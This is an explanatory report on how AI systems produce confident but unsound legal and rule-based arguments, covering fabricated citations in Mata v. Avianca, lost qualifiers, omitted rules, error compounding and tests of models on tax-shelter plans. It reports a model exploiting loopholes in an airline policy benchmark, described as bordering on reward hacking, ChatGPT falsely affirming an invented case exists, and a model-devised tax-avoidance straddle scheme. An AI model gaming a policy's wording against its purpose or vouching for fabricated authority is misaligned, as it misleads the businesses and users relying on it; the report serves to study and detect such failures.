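# Detecting confident but unsound legal and rule-based reasoning by AI systems

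## Legal arguments, citations and the record of AI errors in filings

A legal argument applies a general rule to particular facts to determine what somebody may do, must do or owes. The filer (a lawyer, a person without a lawyer, a taxpayer or a company) submits the argument, and the rule-maker decides whether it is valid. The rule-maker is the court, agency, legislature or, for a company policy, the policy's author, whose reading of the rule settles the matter. AI systems now draft many of these arguments. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, reported using AI on the job in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

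Some AI-written arguments cite court decisions that do not exist. Others cite real law but reach a conclusion that the rule-maker rejects, because a premise is false, a step does not follow, or the argument omits a rule that defeats its conclusion. An argument with any of these faults is unsound. Sound and unsound arguments from the same model look much alike, and both usually read well, so a reviewer has to check the citations, the steps and the conclusion separately.

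### The parts of a legal argument

A legal argument has five parts: the authority, the rule, the facts, the application of the rule to the facts, and the conclusion. The authority is a statute, regulation, decision or piece of official guidance that the filer cites to support a claim. The rule is the general statement the filer takes from the authority.

In 2023, the federal judge P. Kevin Castel described a dispute over a deadline in *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives a passenger two years to sue. Mata was injured in August 2019 and sued in February 2022, about two years and five months later, so Avianca concluded that he had sued too late. Each premise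 and each inference in such an argument is a reasoning step, small enough for a reviewer to judge right or wrong by itself.

In American law, the constitution outranks statutes, which outrank regulations, according to 7Sage's *Legal Writing 1.2*, part of a commercial course for law students. Court decisions interpret all of these, but a decision binds only some other courts. Chapman University tells its students that a higher court's decisions bind the lower courts in its own state or federal circuit (a region with its own federal appeals court). Elsewhere, those decisions are persuasive authority, which a judge may follow or ignore. Secondary sources, such as articles and legal encyclopedias, never bind a court, according to Scalia Law's *Sources of Legal Authority*. Manhattan is in the Second Circuit, so a genuine Second Circuit ruling on Mata's deadline would have bound Castel, but one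 from the Eleventh Circuit, in the southeast of the country, could only have persuaded him.

Mata's lawyers accepted that the Convention governed the suit. They argued, among other things, that Avianca had gone into bankruptcy and that the resulting automatic halt on claims against it (the "stay") had also stopped the two-year clock. If the law had contained such an exception, Avianca's conclusion could have been wrong even though every statement leading to it was true.

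Rules that work in this way are defeasible, meaning that the conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger rule applies. One more true fact can therefore overturn a conclusion, which never happens to a valid conclusion in ordinary deductive logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart with pointing out, in 1949, how central this is to law. In Hart's example, an agreement meets the standard definition of a contract, but a judge can still find that no contract exists because of some further circumstance. Drafters often put the exception in a different place from the rule. Legalese's *Default Reasoning and Exceptions*, the documentation of a programming language for legal texts, uses the example of a benefit for which residents are eligible unless a separate section has disqualified them.

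Philosophers disagree about how far anyone can limit these exceptions. Hart held that nobody can list them all, a claim that Holton examines in *The Exception Proves the Rule*. Courts do add new ones. In an example from 7Sage's *Legal Writing 1.3*, a judge might read an emergency exception into a speed limit near a school. Luís Duarte d'Almeida argues that a rule differs from its exceptions in which side bears the burden of proof, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Allowing for Exceptions* finds his case convincing. On that view, a claimant in court need not rule out every exception, since the opponent has to raise some of them. A company that writes a compliance opinion for its own use has no opponent to raise them. If Hart was right, no checklist of exceptions can prove that an argument is complete.

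### Four kinds of error

The parts of an argument can fail separately. The first two examples in the table come from *Mata*, where ChatGPT invented a decision called *Varghese*, and the last two adapt the benefit for residents.

| Error | Example | How a reviewer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339, a decision that no court ever issued | Look up the citation |
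| Unsupported citation | *In re Rimstat*, a real ruling on sanctions for lawyers, as support for a point about bankruptcy stays | Read the decision |
| Faulty step | Only residents are eligible; Ann is a resident; therefore Ann is eligible | Ask whether the premises are enough for the conclusion |
| Omitted contrary rule | Residents are eligible; Ann is a resident; therefore Ann is eligible (but another section disqualifies her) | Search for law that the argument does not mention |

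A careful reader can find the faulty step from the text alone, because the argument treats residence as sufficient for the benefit when it is only necessary. The omitted rule can't be found this way, because the text contains no sign of it. Relying on a real decision that a higher court has since overturned is a similar error, because the argument omits the later ruling. Lawyers look for such rulings in a citator, a database that records whether later decisions or laws have overruled, limited or repealed an authority.

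Bad citations and unsound arguments do not always occur together. *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) describes *Dec v. Mullin*, a March 2026 federal appeal in which a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases for a correct and undisputed legal standard. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the reverse in Delaware, where a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations in a brief but left the false legal propositions in place.

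### Why fluent text can be wrong

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text, then train it further on answers that people or automated graders have scored.

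Legal writing is full of fixed forms that a language model can imitate. A citation to an American appeals decision consists of two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation such as F.3d, a page number, a court and a year. A model that has learned this pattern can fill in every part plausibly, whether or not the decision exists. ChatGPT gave the nonexistent case *Varghese* a volume and page number that belong to an unrelated case, *J.D. v. Azar*, and a docket number that belongs to another.

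A language model produces fluent sentences by the same process whether the claim is true or false, so neither fluency nor a confident tone is evidence that a claim is correct. When Mata's lawyer asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT's answer was that the case "does indeed exist" and that two commercial databases carried it. Later training rewards correct answers, and newer models invent fewer cases, but their remaining mistakes are just as well written.

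With retrieval, software searches a legal database for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Hicks describes a connector that lets AI assistants look up real cases in CourtListener, the free case-law database of the nonprofit Free Law Project. The user gets authorities that exist and can compare the answer with their text. But the search can miss the governing case, and the model can misread what the search returns. In a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer products have since replaced the ones they tested.

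Users also have to know whether an AI tool is retrieving sources at all. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa recounts how nonexistent authorities got into eight filings by outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm. The lawyer who had used the AI platform wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and that it checked citations.

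### Mata v. Avianca

The deadline dispute in *Mata* became the first famous case of fabricated citations from an AI system. Steven Schwartz, who prepared Mata's reply, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of "super search engine". His first prompt told it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. The answer asserted this without citing any cases. It also wrongly made the matter depend on the country where the suit was filed, whereas courts have generally held that the Convention aims at one uniform time limit. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. He had his conclusion before he had any authority for it, and none of these prompts asked for opposing law.

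His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing of 1 March 2023 after reading it for style, without opening any of the cited cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions, and that the few they had found did not support the claims. The court also searched, could not find several of the decisions, and ordered copies. On 25 April the two lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated.

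Reading those excerpts would have been enough to expose them. *Varghese* begins as a wrongful-death claim by Susan Varghese and becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to board on an overbooked flight. His bankruptcy changes type without explanation, and the text breaks off before any conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". Another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

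Six of the opinions in the filing were invented. Castel found that only one of the real decisions, and part of a second, supported the proposition for which the lawyers had cited it. A reviewer who checked only whether the cited authorities existed would have missed the problems with the real ones.

On 22 June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He based his finding of bad faith on their avoidance of the facts and on false statements to the court. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean soon after Avianca's reply. He also dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) points to a similar ruling eight days before *Mata*, *Scott v. Federal National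 Mortgage Association*, in which a plaintiff without a lawyer had cited several fake cases.

### Charlotin's database

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting rulings of this kind from courts around the world. His AI Hallucination Cases database has become the standard record, and a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, has cited it. eDiscovery Today counted 149 cases in the database in early June 2025. By 29 December it held an estimated 712, about 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill AI (2026), a software vendor, reported 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gave the latest published count, 2,334, on 23 November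 2026. Most of the cases are American, partly because American court records are easier to search.

The total keeps rising, but the flow of new cases has slowed. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, which is little more than half over. The trend is also uncertain because some cases are discovered late. The database has grown by about 1,620 entries since the end of December 2025, but the four quarterly figures add up to only 1,390, so about 230 of the additions are presumably older rulings discovered later. The counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

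Charlotin lists a ruling when a court has found or implied that a party relied on AI-hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, though he includes some rulings in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. Most entries describe the AI tool as "implied", meaning that somebody inferred the use of AI from the errors, and that inference can be wrong. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, a Missouri case on the list, the court at first rejected a lawyer's innocent explanation but later accepted a technical audit that traced the errors to a human source. Other collectors use different criteria. The British barrister Matthew Lee counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, and reached his hundredth in October 2026 (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

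Nobody can calculate an error rate from such a list, because there is no reliable count of the filings drafted with AI. Stanford researchers used a detector to look for AI drafting in 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, and found signs of it in more than a third of those they examined, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. However, the same detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of one set of complaints, depending on its settings.

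The numerator is also incomplete, because the database includes only errors that somebody has noticed. The opposing lawyers in *Dec v. Mullin* missed both nonexistent cases, and the appeals court criticised them for it. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a Connecticut case on the list, the judge remarked that the opponent had no lawyer who could point out the phony citations.

A larger gap is that Charlotin's entries from late 2025 have labels for fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented sources and outdated law, but none for a faulty step in reasoning. The legal-forms company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 documented errors, and Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented cases and 20% false quotations. These shares reflect only the errors that courts record, and a judge can find out in minutes that a cited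 case doesn't exist, so reasoning errors may be more common than the shares suggest.

Tests of AI-written briefs reveal other kinds of faults. Hicks summarises research by the legal-AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A brief with these faults can still cite only real cases. A judge can reject its unsound arguments on the merits, as judges routinely do with human arguments, and if the ruling does not mention AI, the database will not include the case.

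## How plausible steps lead to a conclusion the rule-maker rejects

In TechNewsWorld's *Law Firms Grapple With Hallucinated Legal Logic, Shadow AI*, legal technology specialist Cat Casey says invented legal theories are the hardest AI errors to identify because they pass every citation check.

The following argument, constructed as an illustration, is of this kind. An American employee drives to an office every day and wants to deduct the cost from taxable income. A language model could justify the deduction in five steps:

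1. Section 162 of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute, allows a deduction for business travel.
2. Being an employee is a trade or business (*Primuth v. Commissioner*, a 1970 decision of the US Tax Court).
3. Travel to work from a home that is the taxpayer's principal place of business is deductible (Revenue Ruling 99-7 of the Internal Revenue Service, or IRS, the federal tax agency).
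4. The employee answers work email at home in the evenings, so the home is a place of business.
5. The commute is therefore deductible.

All three authorities exist. The IRS would still refuse the deduction, for several separate reasons.

### A word with two meanings

Section 162 opens by covering the "ordinary and necessary expenses" of carrying on a trade or business. It has no general allowance for business travel. Its travel provision, section 162(a)(2), applies while the taxpayer is away from home in pursuit of a trade or business, according to the law review article *Travel, Transportation, and Commuting Expenses*.

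In everyday English, someone who has left for the office is away from home. In this part of tax law, "home" means the taxpayer's regular or principal place of business, a definition that the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 99-7* (1999) repeats from an earlier ruling. For most employees that place is the office, so the drive there from their house is not travel away from home. An argument that switches between the two meanings can consist entirely of sentences that are true on one reading or the other, so a reviewer who reads one sentence at a time may accept them all.

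Language models also read legal terms in their everyday sense. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, give an example from a textbook on American civil procedure. Marla, from Montana, attends a two-year programme in Denver and is unsure what she will do afterwards. Her legal domicile is wherever she lives with the intent to remain indefinitely, and "indefinitely" requires only that she has no definite plan to leave. She is therefore domiciled in Colorado. Many models chose Montana because the programme lasts only two years, which would make sense if "indefinitely" meant "permanently".

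### Lost qualifiers

In *Primuth*, a corporate executive paid a firm $3,016.43 to find him a new job, and the U.S. Tax Court (1970) let him deduct the fee. The court wrote that a taxpayer "may be" in the trade or business of being an employee, but the model's second step changes "may be" to "is". The court added that the expenses an employee can incur in that business are "rare indeed". It also contrasted the fee with commuting costs, which depend on where people find it convenient to live. So the opinion the argument cites for one of its steps counts against its conclusion.

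Judges have also disagreed about this qualifier. In the U.S. Tax Court case *Drucker v. Commissioner*, a dissenting judge accused the majority of misstating *Primuth* and wrote that an employee is not necessarily in the trade or business of being an employee.

Dropping the word "principal" does more damage. The rule cited from the revenue ruling applies to a home that is the taxpayer's principal place of business, but the argument shows only that this home is *a* place of business. The ruling refers to section 280A(c)(1)(A) for the stricter test, which requires the taxpayer to use part of the home exclusively and regularly as the principal place of business. An employee must also do so for the convenience of the employer. Answering email on the sofa in the evening does not meet these conditions.

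In the ruling, the IRS wrote that any business activity in a home that fails the test is "not sufficient to overcome the inherently personal nature of the residence", and that trips to a regular workplace remain personal expenses. *Rev. Rul. 99-7 Issues* (Baker, 2000), a memorandum from the agency's lawyers that has no force as precedent, applied the same conditions to employees who work partly from home.

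Qualifiers get lost like this because a person or model making a long argument shortens a source once and afterwards works from the short version. Later steps can then follow logically and still be wrong. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) uses the term "propagated error" for a step that follows correctly from an earlier false step. The last step of the commuting argument is an example, since the deduction would follow if any place of business were enough.

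### Omitted rules and outdated text

A reviewer can find the missing word by comparing the argument with its own sources. Finding other faults requires law that the argument never mentions. The most direct example is Treasury regulation section 1.162-2(e), reproduced in FindLaw's *Traveling expenses*, under which commuters' fares "are not considered as business expenses and are not deductible". The rule dates back to at least 1946, when nearly the same sentence appeared in *Commissioner v. Flowers*, a Supreme Court decision that Open Textbooks reprints.

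Taxpayers have tried before to avoid the rule against deducting commuting costs. In *Fausner v. Commissioner* (1973), an airline pilot argued that he drove to work to transport his flight bag and overnight bag. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to let him deduct the cost of his 84-mile round trip.

Suppose the employee has a much stronger case. For her employer's convenience, she does most of her job in a room at home that she uses for nothing else. The home is then her principal place of business, and under the revenue ruling her trips to the office count as business expenses. She still cannot deduct them. An employee's unreimbursed transport costs are "miscellaneous itemized deductions" under the regulation in Bradford Tax Institute's *2-percent floor on miscellaneous itemized deductions*, and section 67 of the Code bars all such deductions for tax years beginning after 2017. The same bar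 would apply to the fee in *Primuth* today, although Congress did not overturn the decision.

Section 67 also shows how a genuine text can mislead because of its date. The bar was originally in subsection (g) and covered only tax years beginning before 2026. In July 2025 Congress removed the end date, moved the bar to subsection (h), and inserted a new subsection (g) about teachers' expenses. These changes apply to tax years beginning after 2025. The amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *2-percent floor on miscellaneous itemized deductions* record them, and San José State University's *§67, 2-percent floor on miscellaneous itemized deductions* marks them up in the text.

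FindLaw's *2-percent floor on miscellaneous itemized deductions*, last updated in January 2024, still shows the old end date for the bar on the deduction. A model that retrieves this copy could conclude that the deduction returned in 2026 and cite a real statute for it. PolicyRisk's *Title 26, Internal Revenue Code*, updated in September 2026, shows the bar still in force. The numbering has also changed, so a filer who cites section 67(g) for the bar on a 2026 return is now citing the definition of educator expenses.

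A cited authority can also come from the wrong body, such as a court in another federal circuit. In tax law, the IRS and the courts sometimes disagree. In Revenue Ruling 99-7, the IRS repeated that it would not follow *Walker v. Commissioner*, a 1993 Tax Court decision on trips between a home and temporary work sites. A taxpayer who relies on *Walker* has a court's support, but the IRS will reject the claim when it examines the return.

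### Small errors that accumulate

The commuting argument has only five steps. A full tax opinion can have dozens, and then even a low error rate matters. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the usual formula. Suppose that an argument has N steps, that each fails with probability ε, that the failures are independent, and that the conclusion is right only if every step is right. The probability of a right conclusion is then

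(1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN).

If an argument has 20 steps and each is independently right 98% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. At 35 steps, that chance falls below half. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models a regulatory question as a chain of 12 steps with an error rate of 3% per step. If those errors were independent, about 69% of the chains would have no errors.

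Real errors are not independent. Suppose again that each of the 20 steps has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors always occurred together, 2% of arguments would contain all of them and 98% would be flawless. If no two errors ever occurred together, 40% of arguments would contain exactly one error and 60% would be flawless. The true share of flawless arguments must lie between 60% and 98%, so the 67% calculated by assuming independence is close to the worst case.

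Errors by one older model, GPT-4o, clustered in some answers and left more of the others flawless. Mishra and colleagues graded every step in models' answers to 175 questions on civil procedure, with the relevant law supplied in the question. GPT-4o's answers contained between five and six premises on average, and 78% of its premises were sound. If its errors had been independent, about 26% of its answers would have had flawless reasoning, but 44.5% did. The 78% and 44.5% figures are approximate because GPT-4o also did the grading. In a check on other models' answers, the automatic grader found about 87% of the errors that human graders found.

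Length also matters less than the formula suggests. Much of the models' text only restated the question or the law, and most errors fell in the smaller part that drew new inferences, so extra steps that restate the facts don't add much risk of error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) similarly argues that the reliability of long model outputs in general depends on a small number of decision points.

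The formula can also be too optimistic. A model that gets 98% of single steps right may do worse when a step depends on many earlier ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested seven models on algebra problems with one to twelve dependent steps. GPT-4o mini solved every problem with up to four steps and none with five or more, and no model solved any with twelve. The paper attributes the failures to compounding and gives 5% per step as an illustrative error rate, but at that rate about 54% of the twelve-step solutions would still be correct. Compounding at a constant rate therefore cannot explain a score of zero. The paper also suggests that GPT-4o mini suddenly loses track of the steps, which fits the results better. Newer models have since replaced those tested and may fail at other lengths or not at all. Even so, nobody can safely predict a model's accuracy on long arguments from its accuracy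 on short ones.

Finally, the formula equates a right conclusion with flawless steps. GPT-4o chose the right option for 74% of the civil procedure questions, so for about 29% of them it reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. An argument that leaves something out can also have correct steps and a wrong conclusion, as when the employee with the proper home office loses the deduction under section 67.

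### Starting from the conclusion

An employee who asks a model how to deduct a commute has already assumed the conclusion that it is deductible, as the lawyer in *Mata* assumed his. The model can stop searching as soon as it finds law that supports the deduction, and nothing in the request directs it to section 67.

Research on tax shelters gives some idea of how readily models go along with a chosen conclusion. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) describes a project called Shelter Check, which aims to build an AI system that would let the IRS, Congress, courts and academics find tax-minimisation strategies before accountants and lawyers do. For this purpose, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, assembled a dataset of 36 known American strategies. They took 29 from the IRS's public register of "listed transactions".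 The register omits details a taxpayer would need, so each strategy took at least nine hours of expert work to reconstruct and verify.

Each entry contains the legal texts, the taxpayer's starting position, the goals and the steps of the plan. In one entry, a foreign owner has an asset with a tax cost of $100 and a market value of $20. The goal is to pass the $80 loss to an American taxpayer through a trust, and one step gives the American a power to take the trust's property. The researchers also wrote a sabotaged version of every plan, changing one step so that the plan must fail. In this example, the changed step gives the power to the foreign owner instead, so the American gets no loss to deduct.

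The researchers then asked models two questions about the plans. One was whether it is *correct* that the plan meets its goals under the law. The other was whether this is at least *viable*, which corresponds to having a "reasonable basis" in some authority. American taxpayers who disclose a position with a reasonable basis may avoid penalties even if the position fails in court. No expert would have called a sabotaged plan viable, let alone correct.

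| Model | Real plans judged viable (of 36) | Sabotaged plans judged viable (of 36) | Sabotaged plans judged correct (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 14 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 31 | 11 |

The zeros are less informative than they seem, because the researchers rewrote the sabotaged steps until the first three models no longer called any sabotaged plan correct. The rewrites ruled out facts that the models in early trials had assumed, without being given them, so that the plan could succeed. The researchers did not tune the steps against the "viable" question, so the viability figures are more informative. When asked whether a plan was arguable instead of whether it would work, those three models accepted between a third and just over half of the plans that could not work. Newer models have replaced all four, and the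 numbers may well have changed. A user who asks whether a deduction is "arguable" should still expect a yes more often than one who asks whether it is correct.

Models could also invent working plans. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave two earlier models only the legal texts, the starting positions and the goals. A tax expert gave the top grade to 11 of o1-preview's 36 plans and 7 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36.

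One of o1-preview's plans appears to be new. The taxpayer becomes the largest participant in a common trust fund, and the fund enters a straddle, a pair of positions in which one gains whatever the other loses. It disposes of the losing position first, while the taxpayer's share is large. The other participants then contribute money, reducing the taxpayer's share, and the fund disposes of the winning position later in the same tax year. The taxpayer ends up with most of the loss and little of the gain.

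*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), by Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, instead uses software agents to search for such schemes by exploring tax rules translated into code. Both methods find plans that work under the given rules, but a court can still reject such a plan because it defeats the purpose of those rules.

### Arguments that follow the text but defeat its purpose

The leading American case is *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). A taxpayer wanted shares held by a company she owned, but a direct transfer would have been taxable as a dividend. She set up a new corporation, moved the shares into it, and received them when she dissolved it a few days later. The tax statute treated a corporate "reorganization" more favorably, and her plan met the statutory definition. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that she had followed the statute's terms, but held that the transaction lay outside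 its "plain intent" because the new corporation had no purpose except to pass on the shares. Her wish to save tax did not decide the case; according to the official summary of the ruling, taxpayers may reduce or avoid tax by any means the law permits.

Courts later developed the economic substance doctrine, which Congress then wrote into section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code (reproduced in the blog post *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit*, 2026). Under the doctrine, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax effects and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax.

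The post concerns a recent and much larger case, in which the telecommunications group Liberty Global found that two provisions of the 2017 tax reform took effect on different dates and arranged a series of transactions to use the gap, as Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms district court economic substance doctrine* explains. The group sought a $110 million refund, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test* (2026). On 21 April 2026 the Tenth Circuit ruled against it. The court denied a $2.4 billion deduction and imposed a 40% penalty, according to Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion*.

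The judges disagreed about when the doctrine applies. Section 7701(o) covers only transactions to which the doctrine is "relevant", and courts must decide relevance as if the section had never been enacted. The majority found the doctrine relevant at least whenever a taxpayer tries to "mechanically utilize" the Code for a benefit that Congress did not intend. In a Tenth Circuit (2026) filing that August, the dissenting judge wrote that this reading relies too much on courts and the government to make the law clear to taxpayers. Davis Polk sees a tension between the decision and a recent Tax Court opinion, so another court might treat the same plan differently.

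Company policies raise the same problem. Anthropic's November 2025 announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, describes a task from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which models act as customer service agents under a written policy. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later than booked. The policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets, but it lets every passenger change cabin and lets passengers in other cabins change flights. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed to upgrade the customer first and then change the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure because the expected response was to refuse.

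In its announcement, Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but added that finding clever ways around constraints could in other contexts count as reward hacking, which means satisfying a rule or scoring method in a way its designers did not intend. In the system card, the technical report on the model, Anthropic wrote that the solution complied with the policy but led to an outcome the policy was meant to prevent. The model also found a second loophole. It cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

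Anthropic submitted corrected airline tasks to the benchmark. The model scored 70.1% on the original tasks and 87.8% on the corrected ones. The corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks and their grading, so the loopholes account for only part of the difference. In a separate check, Anthropic rewrote the policy to forbid every path to a flight change, and the model stopped using the loopholes.

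### A wrong argument or a badly written rule

Some lawyers regard such arguments as simply wrong, because a court applies a statute's purpose along with its words, and a reading that defeats the purpose misstates the law. *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* agrees with the majority and calls the company's steps "farcical". Now that the economic substance doctrine is in the Code, a tax argument that ignores it has the same fault as the commuting argument, because it omits a rule that defeats its conclusion.

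Others blame the rule, because taxpayers have to plan by the text they can read, and Congress created the gap between the two dates in the 2017 reform. A rule's author can close a gap in it. Anthropic similarly advised companies to write policies precisely enough to close loopholes, above all when they want to prevent an outcome and not just one method of reaching it. This is also part of the case for Shelter Check. Two of its 36 strategies come from widely publicised flaws in the wording of the 2017 law, which Congress could correct.

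The airline case is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than *Gregory*. The corporation in *Gregory* did nothing except transfer shares from one owner to another. The airline customer pays for an upgrade and gets a ticket that allows changes, so the airline arguably gets what its rule protects. That defence fails in a variant recorded in the system card, in which the model could move the customer back to basic economy after changing the flights. The customer would then have a basic economy ticket with changed flights, which the policy rules out.

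A real customer service agent could ask a supervisor whether the airline accepts the upgrade route. Few taxpayers get an answer in advance, and those who rely on a literal reading risk a court following the law's purpose instead. In *Liberty Global*, the company lost its deduction and incurred a penalty on a question that divided the judges.

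## How AI errors differ from the errors of human filers

People made unsound legal arguments long before language models did. Roberto Mata sued Avianca in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT was released to the public, so the missed deadline that ended his case was a human error. Lawyers also overstate what a precedent decided and miscopy citations, and some people without lawyers rely on theories that no court accepts.

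AI errors seem to differ from those of human filers in their cause, their appearance, how they spread across filers, and what happens when somebody challenges them. Evidence from courts and tax offices supports part of this contrast, but people also have several of the faults that reviewers tend to associate with chatbots.

### Causes

A lawyer who cites the wrong case has usually misread it, misremembered it or copied someone else's summary. A language model can produce a citation with no source behind it. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) compares this to a person who guesses that the leading Ontario case on spousal support is called *Smith v. Smith*, because Smith is a common surname. The person knows this is a guess, but a chatbot can give the same kind of answer without warning the reader that it may be wrong.

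Tax returns provide a good human baseline because an examiner can work out the correct refund and compare it with the one on the return. *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (McTigue, 2014) describes an undercover test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In early 2014, GAO investigators posed as taxpayers at 19 randomly selected offices of commercial tax preparers in one metropolitan area. They played two roles: a waitress with cash tips and two children, only one of whom lived with her, and a married mechanic with income from side jobs. GAO had prepared correct returns for both with advice from tax experts.

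Only 2 of the 19 preparers calculated the right refund. The errors ranged from $52 too little to $3,718 too much, and 13 refunds were at least $100 too high. Twelve preparers left out income that did not appear on an employer's form. Two of them showed the mechanic what his refund would be with and without the side income, and then left that income out.

The sample is too small to generalise from, and GAO did not visit law firms or certified public accountants. GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2006) reports similar results from an earlier test at 19 outlets of tax preparation chains, where 10 preparers failed to report business income, and 5 of the 10 who had to decide about a child's eligibility for a tax credit got it wrong. GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) still relies on both tests and repeats an estimate from tax audits for 2006 to 2009, which found errors on 60% of returns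 by paid preparers and 50% of returns that taxpayers prepared themselves. That gap does not prove that the preparers were worse, since they handle more of the complicated returns and depend on what their clients tell them.

People invent details too. The Center for Taxpayer Rights recently sent mystery shoppers on 53 visits to tax preparers without professional credentials and found high error rates, according to Thomson Reuters' *New report fuels calls to regulate uncredentialed tax preparers*. Journal of Accountancy's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions review shows* lists made-up deductions among the errors of uncredentialed preparers.

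The 2014 returns also contain two faults that the previous section described in language models. One is the propagated error. A preparer who left out the mechanic's side income made him look poor enough for a tax credit, and then claimed the credit even though he did not qualify. The other is a right answer with a wrong reason. All 19 preparers correctly left out a credit for child care, but many told the mechanic he could not claim it because the babysitter's Social Security number was missing. The actual reason was that he and his wife had paid for child care while they ran errands, and the credit covers only care that lets parents work or look for work.

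Many recorded AI failures also have a human cause, such as the unread citations in *Mata*. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, points to heavy caseloads, unreliable colleagues, and illness or family duties that compete with work. All of these caused mistakes before AI. A chatbot can save an overworked lawyer time, but it also adds a new way to make errors.

### Appearance

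Careless human work often contains visible mistakes, such as misspelled names and missing dates, that lead a reader to check the rest more closely. A chatbot can remove those signs without improving the argument. In a case described in The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*, a plaintiff without a lawyer used ChatGPT and Claude to write a new complaint after the court had dismissed an earlier one. The new complaint was neatly typed and came with 50 additional filings, including a "Case Law Synthesis" of supposedly helpful precedents. Court staff had to read and catalogue every filing before Judge Patrick J. Schiltz dismissed the case again.

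Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for this pattern in 12,842 federal complaints by people without lawyers. Nobody had recorded which filers used AI, so the study scored each complaint on how little its sentences varied in length, how often it used words typical of AI writing, and how varied its vocabulary was. It flagged complaints above a threshold that few had reached before ChatGPT. Among complaints written without a court's standard form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. The table compares flagged and unflagged complaints of this kind filed after the release.

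| Measure | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Closed cases that the court dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Closed cases that ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
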